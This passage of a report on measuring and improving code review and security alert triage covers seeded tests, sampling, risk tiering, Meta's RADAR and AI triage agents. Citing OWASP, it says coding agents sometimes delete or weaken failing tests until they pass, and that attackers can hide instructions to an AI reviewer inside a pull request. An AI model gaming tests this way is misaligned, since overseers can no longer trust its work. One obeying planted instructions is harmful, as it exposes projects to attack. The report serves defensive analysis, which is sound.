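This is a fair point about harmless changes, such as the wording of a help page, but security outcomes can stay the same for a long time after the checks have weakened. Suppose the 100 flaws in the earlier example represent a year's work, and one in 200 of the vulnerabilities that reach customers causes an incident the company notices within the year. If 25 vulnerabilities reach customers, the company has about an 88% chance of noticing no incidents that year. If 204 do, about eight times as many, the chance is still 36%.

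Attackers also choose when bad results appear. For more than two years, Jia Tan's contributions to xz appeared to be good work, and they earned Tan the access needed to insert the backdoor. In January 2024, the project's results would have given little reason to doubt its controls.

Even if no attacker takes an interest, unread approvals mislead the people who depend on them. A company that openly decides an automated reviewer is enough for certain changes can check that tool more closely, but if reviewers approve changes without reading them, the company is relying on the tool without knowing it. When a serious flaw turns up, nobody can tell which of the other approved changes someone read.

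## How can a team measure whether its reviews and alerts still work?

A team can start with records it already has. The code platform stores who approved each pull request and when, and most scanners log what happened to each alert. A sudden change in these records is worth investigating, but every measure can also get worse for harmless reasons:

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
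| --- | --- | --- |
| Review time against change size | Reviewers approve large changes within minutes | The reviewer helped to write the code, or a program generated most of it |
| Share of changes with no human review | It rises | The team chose to leave low-risk changes to automated review |
| Share of silent approvals | It rises | Tools now catch the problems that reviewers used to mention |
| Comments per thousand lines | They fall | Changes contain more copied code, or reviewers have stopped commenting on style |
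| Share of alerts never opened | It rises | The team opens the riskiest alerts first, or one update cleared many at once |
| Share of alerts closed within seconds | It rises | Someone closed duplicates in bulk, or recognised a familiar pattern |
| Share of alerts that lead to a fix | It falls | A new scanner raises correct but unimportant warnings |
| Age of open alerts | It rises | Minor alerts are waiting for a planned upgrade |
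| Number of exclusions | It grows | The company runs more programs, each with its own harmless quirks |

He and colleagues measured review time from the first human review to merging, so a long time may only mean that the change was waiting, as at Chromium OS. Short times are more informative. A reviewer who approves a 600-line change 40 seconds after its author submits it can't have read it in that time.

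Teams also need to exclude automated accounts from their counts. At the company that doubled its output, bots produced about 38% of review records and about half of all comments. If bots are included, a change that nobody has read could appear to have been discussed at length.

Even a human comment may concern the wrong part of a change. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 69% of them, the instruction file was part of a larger code change. The paper calls it "review hollowing" when a review never engages with the instruction file. A team can look for the same problem by counting comments separately for sensitive files, such as those that handle logins or payments.

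The fix rate for alerts shows how often people act on them, but not whether the problems they fix are dangerous. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) separates the warnings that developers act on from those that are probably real bugs. Developers can also be right to ignore a warning. In an example from *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a scanner reported an unused field and advised developers to delete it, but deleting it would have broken the program. A later version of the scanner corrected the mistake.

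Many exclusions lack such a good reason. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) found in *Quieting the Static* that false positives accounted for only a minor share of the warnings developers had suppressed. Many suppressions added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that leave work for later.

Bodkin and colleagues warn that neither stable nor worsening figures prove whether people still understand the code. The figures are more useful for deciding where to look more closely.

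### Checking a sample again

To estimate how many flaws get past reviewers, a team can pick approved changes at random and have a skilled person review each one carefully, without seeing the first reviewer's comments. Suppose reviewers caught 30 vulnerabilities last quarter and approved 4,000 changes. A second review of 200 of those changes finds a vulnerability in three. At that rate, about 60 of the 4,000 contain one, so the original reviewers caught about 30 out of 90, or a third.

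Three finds are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 20 to about 170 vulnerable changes, so the reviewers may have caught from 15% to 60% of the vulnerabilities. The second reviewer will also have missed some, so the true share is probably lower than the estimate. At half an hour per change, the exercise takes 100 hours.

The same method works for dismissed alerts. The person rechecking them shouldn't know the first verdict, and the sample should include some alerts that colleagues took seriously. Otherwise the checker may assume that every alert is false.

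A smaller sample is enough to find out whether a problem exists at all. If a share p of all items would fail a careful check, the chance of finding at least one failure among n random items is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% failure rate, 22 items give a 90% chance of finding a failure. With a 5% rate, it takes 45.

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. A software team could adapt this by asking a reviewer to explain a change they approved last week, including how it could fail. Bodkin and colleagues recommend giving short notice, so that people can't cram, and keeping the results out of performance reviews. They acknowledge the lack of real-world experience with the method.

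### Tracing a flaw back to its review

When a team learns of a vulnerability that its reviewers missed, it can find the change that introduced it, as Paul and colleagues did for Chromium OS, and look up the review. It can then record the size of the change, how long the review took, how many other reviews the reviewer did that week, and whether anyone had dismissed an alert about the same lines.

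The team should also collect these facts for a random set of ordinary changes, for comparison. If 80% of escaped vulnerabilities had a silent approval, and so did 80% of all changes, that is no evidence against silent approvals.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, who would track how many defects appear, how long they take to surface and how much review each one received. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these measures lag. A vulnerability that surfaces today may reflect how the team worked two years ago.

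### What airports learned from fake threats

In a seeded test, a team places a known flaw or dangerous request among ordinary items and records whether the reviewer catches it, as in the permission-prompt experiment with Claude Code.

Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. Usually 1% to 4% of bags get such an image. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.

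In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to distinguish a screener's skill from luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. With roughly 100 tests per person in half a year, reliability reached 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals require at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 tests per person in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when most screeners scored so highly that it was hard to tell them apart.

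The scores also predicted performance on a more realistic task. The airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of them. Screeners whose test scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of catching an item, which would raise a 79% catch rate to about 85%. Screeners found more of the projected images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

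One reason is that some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About a third had visible errors or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the errors can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

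The evidence that fake threats improve detection is weaker. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a growing share of the fake images over the four years, but there was no comparison group that worked without them. The rise could reflect training, experience or better hiring, or screeners may have come to recognise the images. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide from a British centre for security research, expresses doubt that the images look real enough to make threats seem more common. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. The bursts of frequent targets mentioned earlier improved detection but also increased false alarms.

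Teams may also collect results without using them. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2016 that some American airports had not sent their results to the national database, which limited the use of those results in training. A later GAO report, *Aviation Security*, concluded that the agency in charge of airport screening had improved its undercover tests but still needed to address the weaknesses they had exposed.

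### Ten catches out of 40

Suppose a software team plants 40 flaws over a quarter, about three a week, and reviewers catch 10. The estimated detection rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. This estimate is precise enough to rule out that reviewers catch at least half of such flaws, but not to distinguish a team that catches 15% from one that catches 35%, which stops more than twice as many.

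Changes from one quarter to the next are also hard to detect. If reviewers catch 15 of the next 40 planted flaws, the catch rate appears to have risen by half, from 25% to 37.5%, but chance could easily explain the difference. They would have to catch about 20 to show a clear improvement, or no more than two to show a clear decline. Reliably detecting a true rise from 25% to 37.5% would take about 215 planted flaws in each quarter.

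Results for a particular kind of flaw are even less certain. If 10 of the 40 flaws concern access control and reviewers catch one, the interval runs from about 2% to 40%.

These intervals account only for the random error of a small sample. If the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, the estimate will be too high no matter how many the team plants. Vulnerabilities from the project's past can make realistic tests, as long as the reviewers don't remember them. The team should also count how often reviewers object to sound changes.

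### Running the tests safely and fairly

A planted flaw must never reach a release. It is safest in a copy of a pull request that nobody intends to merge and that stays blocked from merging even after approval. Whoever plants the flaw should keep a record of the altered lines outside the codebase so the release system can block any version that contains them. Reviewers should learn whether they caught the flaw as soon as they submit their decision. For a fake alert, someone on duty has to know about the test so they can step in before analysts disconnect a server or call a customer.

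Reviewers should know that tests take place, as the airport's screeners did, but not when. If this knowledge makes them more careful, a permanent programme still reflects their usual performance, because they are equally aware of testing on days without a test. A one-off test that everyone expects may make the team look better than it usually is. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who are told that a suspicious image was not a test may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A reviewer could make the same mistake about a suspicious line of code.

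The team should first use the results to check whether workload affects what reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers caught eight of the 20 flaws the team planted in quiet weeks and two of the 20 it planted in busy weeks. This suggests that people miss more when they have too much to read, although chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

Individual scores would be almost useless. If eight reviewers share the 40 tests, each gets five, and someone who normally catches 25% has a 24% chance of catching none. About two of the eight would score zero even if all were equally good. The TSA, the American agency in charge of airport screening, similarly says its undercover tests are "not a test of how good our officers are".

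### When a measure becomes a target

If managers reward people for a better number, people can often improve it without checking anything more carefully:

| Measure | How to improve it without better checking |
| --- | --- |
| Review time against change size | Leave the page open for half an hour before approving |
| Share of changes with no human review | Approve every change unread |
| Share of silent approvals | Add "looks good" to each approval |
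| Comments per thousand lines | Split one remark into five, or comment on spelling |
| Share of alerts never opened | Open them all in bulk |
| Share of alerts closed within seconds | Wait a few minutes before closing them |
| Share of alerts that lead to a fix | Fix the easiest ones, and switch off rules that find difficult problems |
| Age of open alerts | Close the oldest as "won't fix" |
| Number of exclusions | Replace ten narrow exclusions with one broad one |
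| Flaws found in a second review | Give the job to a lenient colleague |
| Escaped vulnerabilities | Record them as ordinary bugs |
| Planted flaws caught | Warn colleagues about the tests, or learn to recognise the style of whoever writes them |

Empty comments are hard to filter out. Duma and colleagues tried to separate remarks such as "LGTM" from other reviews, but the people sorting the comments disagreed so often that the researchers merged the two categories.

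Watching for the side effects of gaming is more practical. He and colleagues, for example, checked whether developers had met the company's target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Splitting would have made changes shorter, but the median length had grown, and the share of changes with ten lines or fewer had dropped by nine percentage points. A team can check its reviews similarly. If silent approvals fall after a manager sets a target, but reviewers don't request more corrections or catch more planted flaws than before, they have probably just started writing more comments.

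## Which remedies have evidence behind them?

An overloaded team can reduce what arrives, choose more carefully what to read, improve its alerts or add capacity. The evidence for these remedies ranges from randomised experiments to opinion:

| What it changes | Remedy | Type of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrivals | Smaller changes | Field comparison at Chromium OS |
| Arrivals | Checks by the author before submission | Opinion survey |
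| Arrivals | Limits on what people may submit | Opinion, and one project's experience before and after |
| Arrivals | Safe libraries | Inference from experiments and field data |
| Attention | An instruction to look for security flaws | Randomised experiment |
| Attention | Tiering by risk | Field comparison at one company |
| Alert quality | Warnings that appear during code review | Before-and-after comparison at Facebook |
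| Alert quality | Risk-based alerting | Test on recorded alerts |
| Capacity | AI code reviewers | Opinion survey, and a company's estimate |
| Capacity | AI triage | Test on recorded alerts |

### Reducing what reviewers receive

Splitting a large change into small ones is meant to help reviewers miss less. It doesn't save them time, since three changes of 200 lines take about as long to read as one of 600, and the reviewer has to open and approve each of them. At Chromium OS, each additional directory in a change was associated with about a quarter lower odds of catching a vulnerability. If the directories caused the difference, a reviewer with a 50% chance of catching a flaw in a one-directory change would have about a 30% chance in a four-directory one. But splitting can also hide a flaw. If one pull request adds the invoice page and another adds its permission check, a reviewer who sees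 only the page may assume that the check will come later.

Developers themselves favour having authors do more before they ask for a review. Newman and colleagues asked survey respondents which two of 14 strategies had helped most. The table shows seven of them:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
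| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made it that way | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, for example by passing its tests, before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to reviewing | 31% | 11% |

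These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues warn that they don't show that a strategy works. The ranking also favours common strategies, because more people can recommend them. Assuming respondents chose only from strategies they had come across, 61% of those who knew about blocking large changes picked it, compared with 66% for self-review and 35% for extra people or hours.

An author's explanation of a change could save reviewers measurable time if it is accurate. If it cut the hypothetical team's reviews from 40 minutes to 30, the team could review 160 changes a week instead of 120.

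Self-review is less promising for security, because few people look for security flaws unless something prompts them. An AI reviewer could prompt them to look. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting a change, then uses AI to check whether they did.

Limits on submissions reduce arrivals more directly, but the effect may not last. Reports to curl fell after the project stopped paying for them, then rose well above their old level. A cap on open pull requests, like GitHub's, can still help when authors submit changes nobody needs. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 26% of respondents said that at least half the time they came across pull requests that addressed something unimportant or unnecessary.

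Some projects have considered banning AI-written contributions. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records a vote by the volunteers who produce the operating system. One proposal would have banned such contributions, partly on the grounds that reviewing newcomers' AI output strains reviewers and can burn them out. It lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. The winning text allows AI tools but asks contributors to seek agreement before they submit patches or bug reports in bulk.

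A safe library can make a whole class of flaws hard to write. In the 2021 experiment, the program pasted an employee number into a database query. A library that always takes the query and the user's input separately would have prevented this, because the database would never treat the input as a command. Reviewers would then only need to check that nobody had bypassed the library, and a simple search can do most of that checking.

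Shared libraries and safer languages are best aimed at flaws that reviewers tend to miss. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers caught every call to a dangerous function, so a library that replaced those functions would mainly save time. Reviewers mostly missed faulty access control. A function that returns only the logged-in customer's invoices would remove the flaw on the invoice page and might prevent similar mistakes elsewhere. Reviewers also mostly missed code that used memory after the program had released it, which a language that manages memory automatically could often have prevented. The study didn't test either remedy, so their benefit is inferred from what reviewers missed. One drawback of a shared library is that a fault in it affects every program that relies on it.

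### Which changes need a specialist?

Telling reviewers to look for security flaws is the best-tested way to direct their attention, and it takes the least effort. In a randomised experiment, this instruction tripled the share of reviewers who found at least one of two planted vulnerabilities. It doesn't help with changes that nobody opens, so an overloaded team also has to decide what to read.

Tiering by risk means setting a different minimum level of review for different kinds of change. Part of the list can come from OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, published by a non-profit organisation that issues free security guidance. It recommends named reviewers for sensitive files, such as release scripts and the instruction files that steer coding agents. It also asks for closer scrutiny of any file that runs automatically when someone builds, tests or releases the software. Together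 with the areas where SRLabs finds that security issues concentrate, this suggests three tiers:

| Tier | Typical changes | Minimum review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Logins, permissions, payments, release scripts, agents' instruction files | A security specialist |
| Middle | New features and other changes to what the program does | A developer other than the author |
| Low | Wording of help pages, or mechanical edits by a tool that someone has already vetted | Automated checks only |

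The system that assigns tiers should base them on the files a change touches, not on the change's description. OWASP warns that agents often edit files unrelated to their task, and that reviewers who focus on the stated purpose overlook these edits. It calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, but cites no measurements.

Meta already lets many changes merge without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of a typical change doubled in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer was producing roughly three times as much code. Meanwhile, reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours.

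Meta's system, RADAR, puts most changes through several filters. It first excludes some categories, including open-source code and code covered by American rules on financial reporting. A statistical model then ranks changes by how likely they are to cause trouble. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify. The limit is 20% for AI tools that do narrow, repetitive jobs, or 50% for jobs on an approved list. To qualify, such a job needs a 60-day record without incidents and with few reverts or human rejections, and only a limited number of its changes can merge this way each day. Finally, an AI reviewer must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. Simple edits by a fixed program can skip the AI reviewer if someone has approved the program.

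RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in running services) one fiftieth as often. This shows that such a system can work at a large scale, but not that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble.

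The risk model alone could produce much of that difference. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes cause 40% of incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change, regardless of how well anyone reviews them. A fairer test would compare changes that a person reviewed with changes that RADAR merged, all with equally low scores.

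The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so the figure probably means human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The median time spent in review was 35% shorter.

Production incidents, like reverts, are an imperfect guide to security, so a model trained mainly on incidents might rank the flawed invoice page as safe. Meta's AI reviewer looks for vulnerabilities such as SQL injection and login bypasses. But it also treats added tests as safe, and Jia Tan hid the xz backdoor in files that looked like test data. Meta has more control over who submits code than a volunteer project does, so the danger may be smaller there.

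### What a wrong tier costs

Suppose the invented team gets a risk score like the one in Meta's example. Each week it flags 37 of the 372 changes, and those contain 60% of the dangerous ones. One of the two reviewers is a security specialist. The flagged changes get an hour each, which leaves 43 hours for half-hour reviews of 86 others. The remaining 249 merge after automated checks. As before, suppose that people catch 61% of the vulnerabilities in what they read, and ignore anything the automated checks catch:

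| Tier | Changes a week | Hours of review | Dangerous changes, out of every 100 | Caught by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 37 | 37 | 60 | 37 |
| Middle | 86 | 43 | 10 | 6 |
| Low | 249 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 372 | 80 | 100 | 43 |

If the same team read 160 changes chosen at random, it would catch about 26 of every 100 dangerous changes. Tiering raises this to 43 without any extra hours. The gain depends on the accuracy of the score. If the high tier contained less than about 23% of the dangerous changes, the team would catch more by choosing changes at random and spending half an hour on each.

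To see what a mistake costs, suppose an escaped vulnerability does $20,000 of harm on average. Most do none, but a few cost millions. At $100 an hour, a half-hour review costs $50. Reading a dangerous change prevents 61% of the harm on average, or $12,200. Mistakenly putting one dangerous change in the low tier therefore cancels the savings from skipping review of 244 harmless ones.

The same numbers show how safe the low tier has to be. Let p be the chance that a change is dangerous, d the chance that a reviewer would notice, C the average harm and r the cost of the review. Skipping the review saves money only if

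p × d × C < r

Here p has to be below 1 in 244. If 1% of all the team's changes are dangerous, about 1 in 225 low-tier changes are dangerous, which is slightly above that limit. If the average harm were $200,000, the limit would be 1 in 2,440 and the low tier would be far too risky.

The team can't assume it knows p, so it needs to review a random sample of the low-tier changes that would otherwise go unread. If 1 in 225 of those changes is dangerous, reading ten a week for six months gives about a 69% chance that the sample includes at least one dangerous change, and the reviewer might still miss it. Planting flaws in the low tier would show sooner whether the automated checks catch anything.

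### Combining alerts into one score

Showing a warning at the right moment can make people much more likely to act on it, as Facebook found with Infer. Risk-based alerting instead changes which alerts analysts see first. It adds up evidence about the same computer or user, since several weak signs together may point to an attack. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one machine in one day could mean someone is stealing data.

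Companies that adopted risk-based alerting have reported large drops in alerts, with 80% fewer at one and 800 times fewer at another. These figures don't show how many of the alerts removed were real. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* tested the method on eight sets of recorded alerts from one company network and four test environments. The researchers knew which alerts came from attacks. In one week at the company, six rules in a single tool raised 15,060 alerts.

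The researchers gave each alert a score based on five assumptions. An alert should rank higher if

- the rule behind it has a high severity rating,
- many other alerts concern the same machine or user at about the same time,
- those alerts come from several different rules,
- alerts of its kind are rare, or
- it doesn't recur at regular intervals, as alerts about routine automated tasks do.

They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The last column estimates what this means for a team that can read only a tenth of its alerts. It assumes that real alerts are rare and that the scores follow normal curves, as in the earlier discussion of signal detection:

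| How the alerts are ranked | Average score | Real alerts in the top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.50 | 10% |
| Severity rating alone | 0.72 | 32% |
| Best single assumption | 0.87 | 62% |
| All five combined | 0.92 | 76% |

The combined ranking would show the team more than twice as many real alerts as ranking by severity alone. Its performance also varied less across the eight sets, with a standard deviation of 0.09 compared with 0.21 for severity alone. In a set where ranking by severity performed one standard deviation below its average, it would be little better than a random order.

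By this estimate, the team would still leave 24% of real alerts unread. It would miss a smaller share of attacks, because one attack often raises several alerts. The greatest risk is an attack that raises only one, as the cryptocurrency mining at the supercomputing centre in Illinois did. That alert's rarity would have raised its rank, but a score that also ranks large groups of alerts higher might have placed it below a noisy, harmless event.

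The study is a stronger reason to adopt the method than companies' own success stories, and the method needs no training data. However, the study measured a ranking, not analysts' behavior, so it can't show whether analysts would trust their alerts more. The 0.92 also came from a combination that did well on these recordings, so other networks may see a smaller gain.

Code scanners raise different kinds of alerts, and the same assumptions may not apply to them. When a scanner reports the same mistake in 50 places, the mistake may be real, or the scanner may have repeated one false alarm 50 times. Grouping alerts by the repair they need seems safer, as with the shop that could clear 960 alerts with 40 updates.

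### Do AI reviewers add capacity?

AI reviewers could add capacity faster than hiring, and most developers who use them say they help. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of those asked said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made it worse. For speed, 68% reported an improvement and 11% said reviews had become slower.

Yet people who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up with the number of pull requests, and those who had personally used it were slightly more likely to report difficulty. Newman and colleagues suggest that people turn to AI because they are overloaded, which fits their interviews. The two results are also compatible. If AI cut the time per review by a quarter while the number of pull requests doubled, total review time would still rise by half. The two sets of answers also came from different groups of respondents.

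AI reviewers also create some work. Of the developers asked about AI comments, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid, and 28% said the feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried just as often that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. If that worry is justified, adding an automated check could weaken the human review.

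None of these answers measures how many vulnerabilities AI reviewers catch, and neither do merge rates. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, by Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, recommends that a human approve every merge, partly because pull requests with comments only from bots were merged less often than those with comments only from people. But a good reviewer may lower the merge rate by exposing bad changes.

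Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This evidence comes closer because it concerns known failures. If such a tool also caught a third of the vulnerabilities in the invented team's low tier, the total caught would rise from 43 to 53 of every 100. This may be optimistic, because Anthropic was assessing its own tool and the bugs weren't necessarily security flaws. The estimate also doesn't include false alarms. In the test with permission prompts, Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, but judging one command is a much narrower task than reviewing a pull request.

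An AI reviewer is most useful when it catches what the coding agent missed. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues point out that the same company often supplies both the agent and the reviewer, which could give them similar blind spots. Asking the same AI for a second opinion may not help much, judging by experience with security alerts.

### Letting AI triage security alerts

Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of using AI agents, and all five missed many of the alerts that came from an attack. In two of them, the AI reviewed its own work, which made the results worse. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong with one method, and corrected 25 but made 132 wrong with the other. The AI mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of looking for more.

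The researchers then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among four agents. One decides what evidence to look for, and another searches for it. The first agent then commits to a decision, and a third agent, which took no part in the investigation, tries to refute it. A fourth agent, the judge, can send the case back for more evidence. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a human.

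AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, including about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. If it passed on harmless alerts at the same rate at the supercomputing centre, where about 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic handling, analysts would still receive roughly 160 harmless alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 27 hours a day, which nine people could manage.

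The test was easier than those figures suggest, though. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about errors on a web server, and neither rule raised any alerts about harmless activity in the sample. A person who knew this could have done as well as AIDA with one instruction:

| Method | Attack alerts missed | All alerts passed to analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five common approaches | 40.4% to 70.2% | 8.5% to 14.0% |
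| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Pass on everything from the two web server rules | 2.2% | 17.6% |

The last row isn't a practical alternative, because nobody could have chosen those two rules without knowing the answers, but it shows that nearly all of AIDA's score depends on recognising two repetitive kinds of alert. Only five alerts came from other steps of the attack, including two from when the attacker gained more powerful access. AIDA could have missed all five and still scored above 97%. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying how other systems failed on the same alerts.

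The failures of the five common approaches are therefore more informative than AIDA's success, because those agents dismissed many alerts that should have been fairly easy to judge. A team that wants to use AI for triage could first let it rank alerts or collect evidence, and let it close alerts only after people have rechecked a sample of its dismissals.

### Should a person review every change?

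The OWASP and Debian texts that Newman and colleagues cite as requiring human review of all pull requests are narrower than that. OWASP's rule covers only AI-generated code, which a developer must approve before it merges. The approval should mean that the developer has reviewed and understood the code, and OWASP says that comments from an AI reviewer are no substitute. Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, and holds them responsible for the result, but it doesn't require a second reviewer for every change.

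Debian's wording leaves open whether the person who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer. In an analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, 40% of agents' pull requests on GitHub were examined only by the person who had instructed the agent. Debian's wording would allow this, but a company that wants an independent check would have to require review by someone else.

OWASP mainly argues that someone has to be accountable for the code, and an AI tool can't be. It also gives reasons to distrust fully automated checks. Agents sometimes delete a failing test or weaken it until it passes, so tests written by the same agent as the code aren't an independent check. An attacker can also hide instructions to the AI reviewer inside the pull request. Human reviewers can be deceived too, as the xz case showed, but a hidden instruction could work on every project that uses the same tool.

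Some developers also want to keep reading code because it helps them follow changes in the product. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees was reluctant to hand review to an agent, calling it "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product."

The opposing view is that human review delays work that machines can do. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the chief technology officer of StrongDM, writes that the company's rules forbid people to write or review code. They supply specifications and scenarios, which describe what the software should do in particular situations, and agents revise the code until it passes. Newman and colleagues also name OpenAI as a company that has built software with little or no human involvement.

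Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. It describes the rule as especially striking because StrongDM makes security infrastructure. However, the payment card standard accepts automated review without a human reader.

Once someone has written a scenario in which customer 1001 requests customer 1002's invoice, the system can repeat it for every later change, whereas a reviewer can tire of checking. But somebody has to think of the scenario first. A reviewer might notice the missing permission check without having planned to look for it, though reviewers at Chromium OS mostly overlooked flaws of this kind.

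A universal rule is weak if it doesn't give reviewers time to follow it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* makes this criticism of Debian's decision. It cites an analysis by OX Security, which found that AI-written code was no worse line for line than human code, but that there was much more of it. Review is one of the first steps that teams cut when volume grows.

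The case for universal review is therefore strongest where reviewers have time to read everything, or where almost any change could do serious harm. The invented team meets neither condition. If it requires human approval for all 372 changes, reviewers will probably approve them all, many without reading the code. It could instead let 249 merge after automated checks, without human review. It would then at least know which changes had not been reviewed and could examine a sample later.
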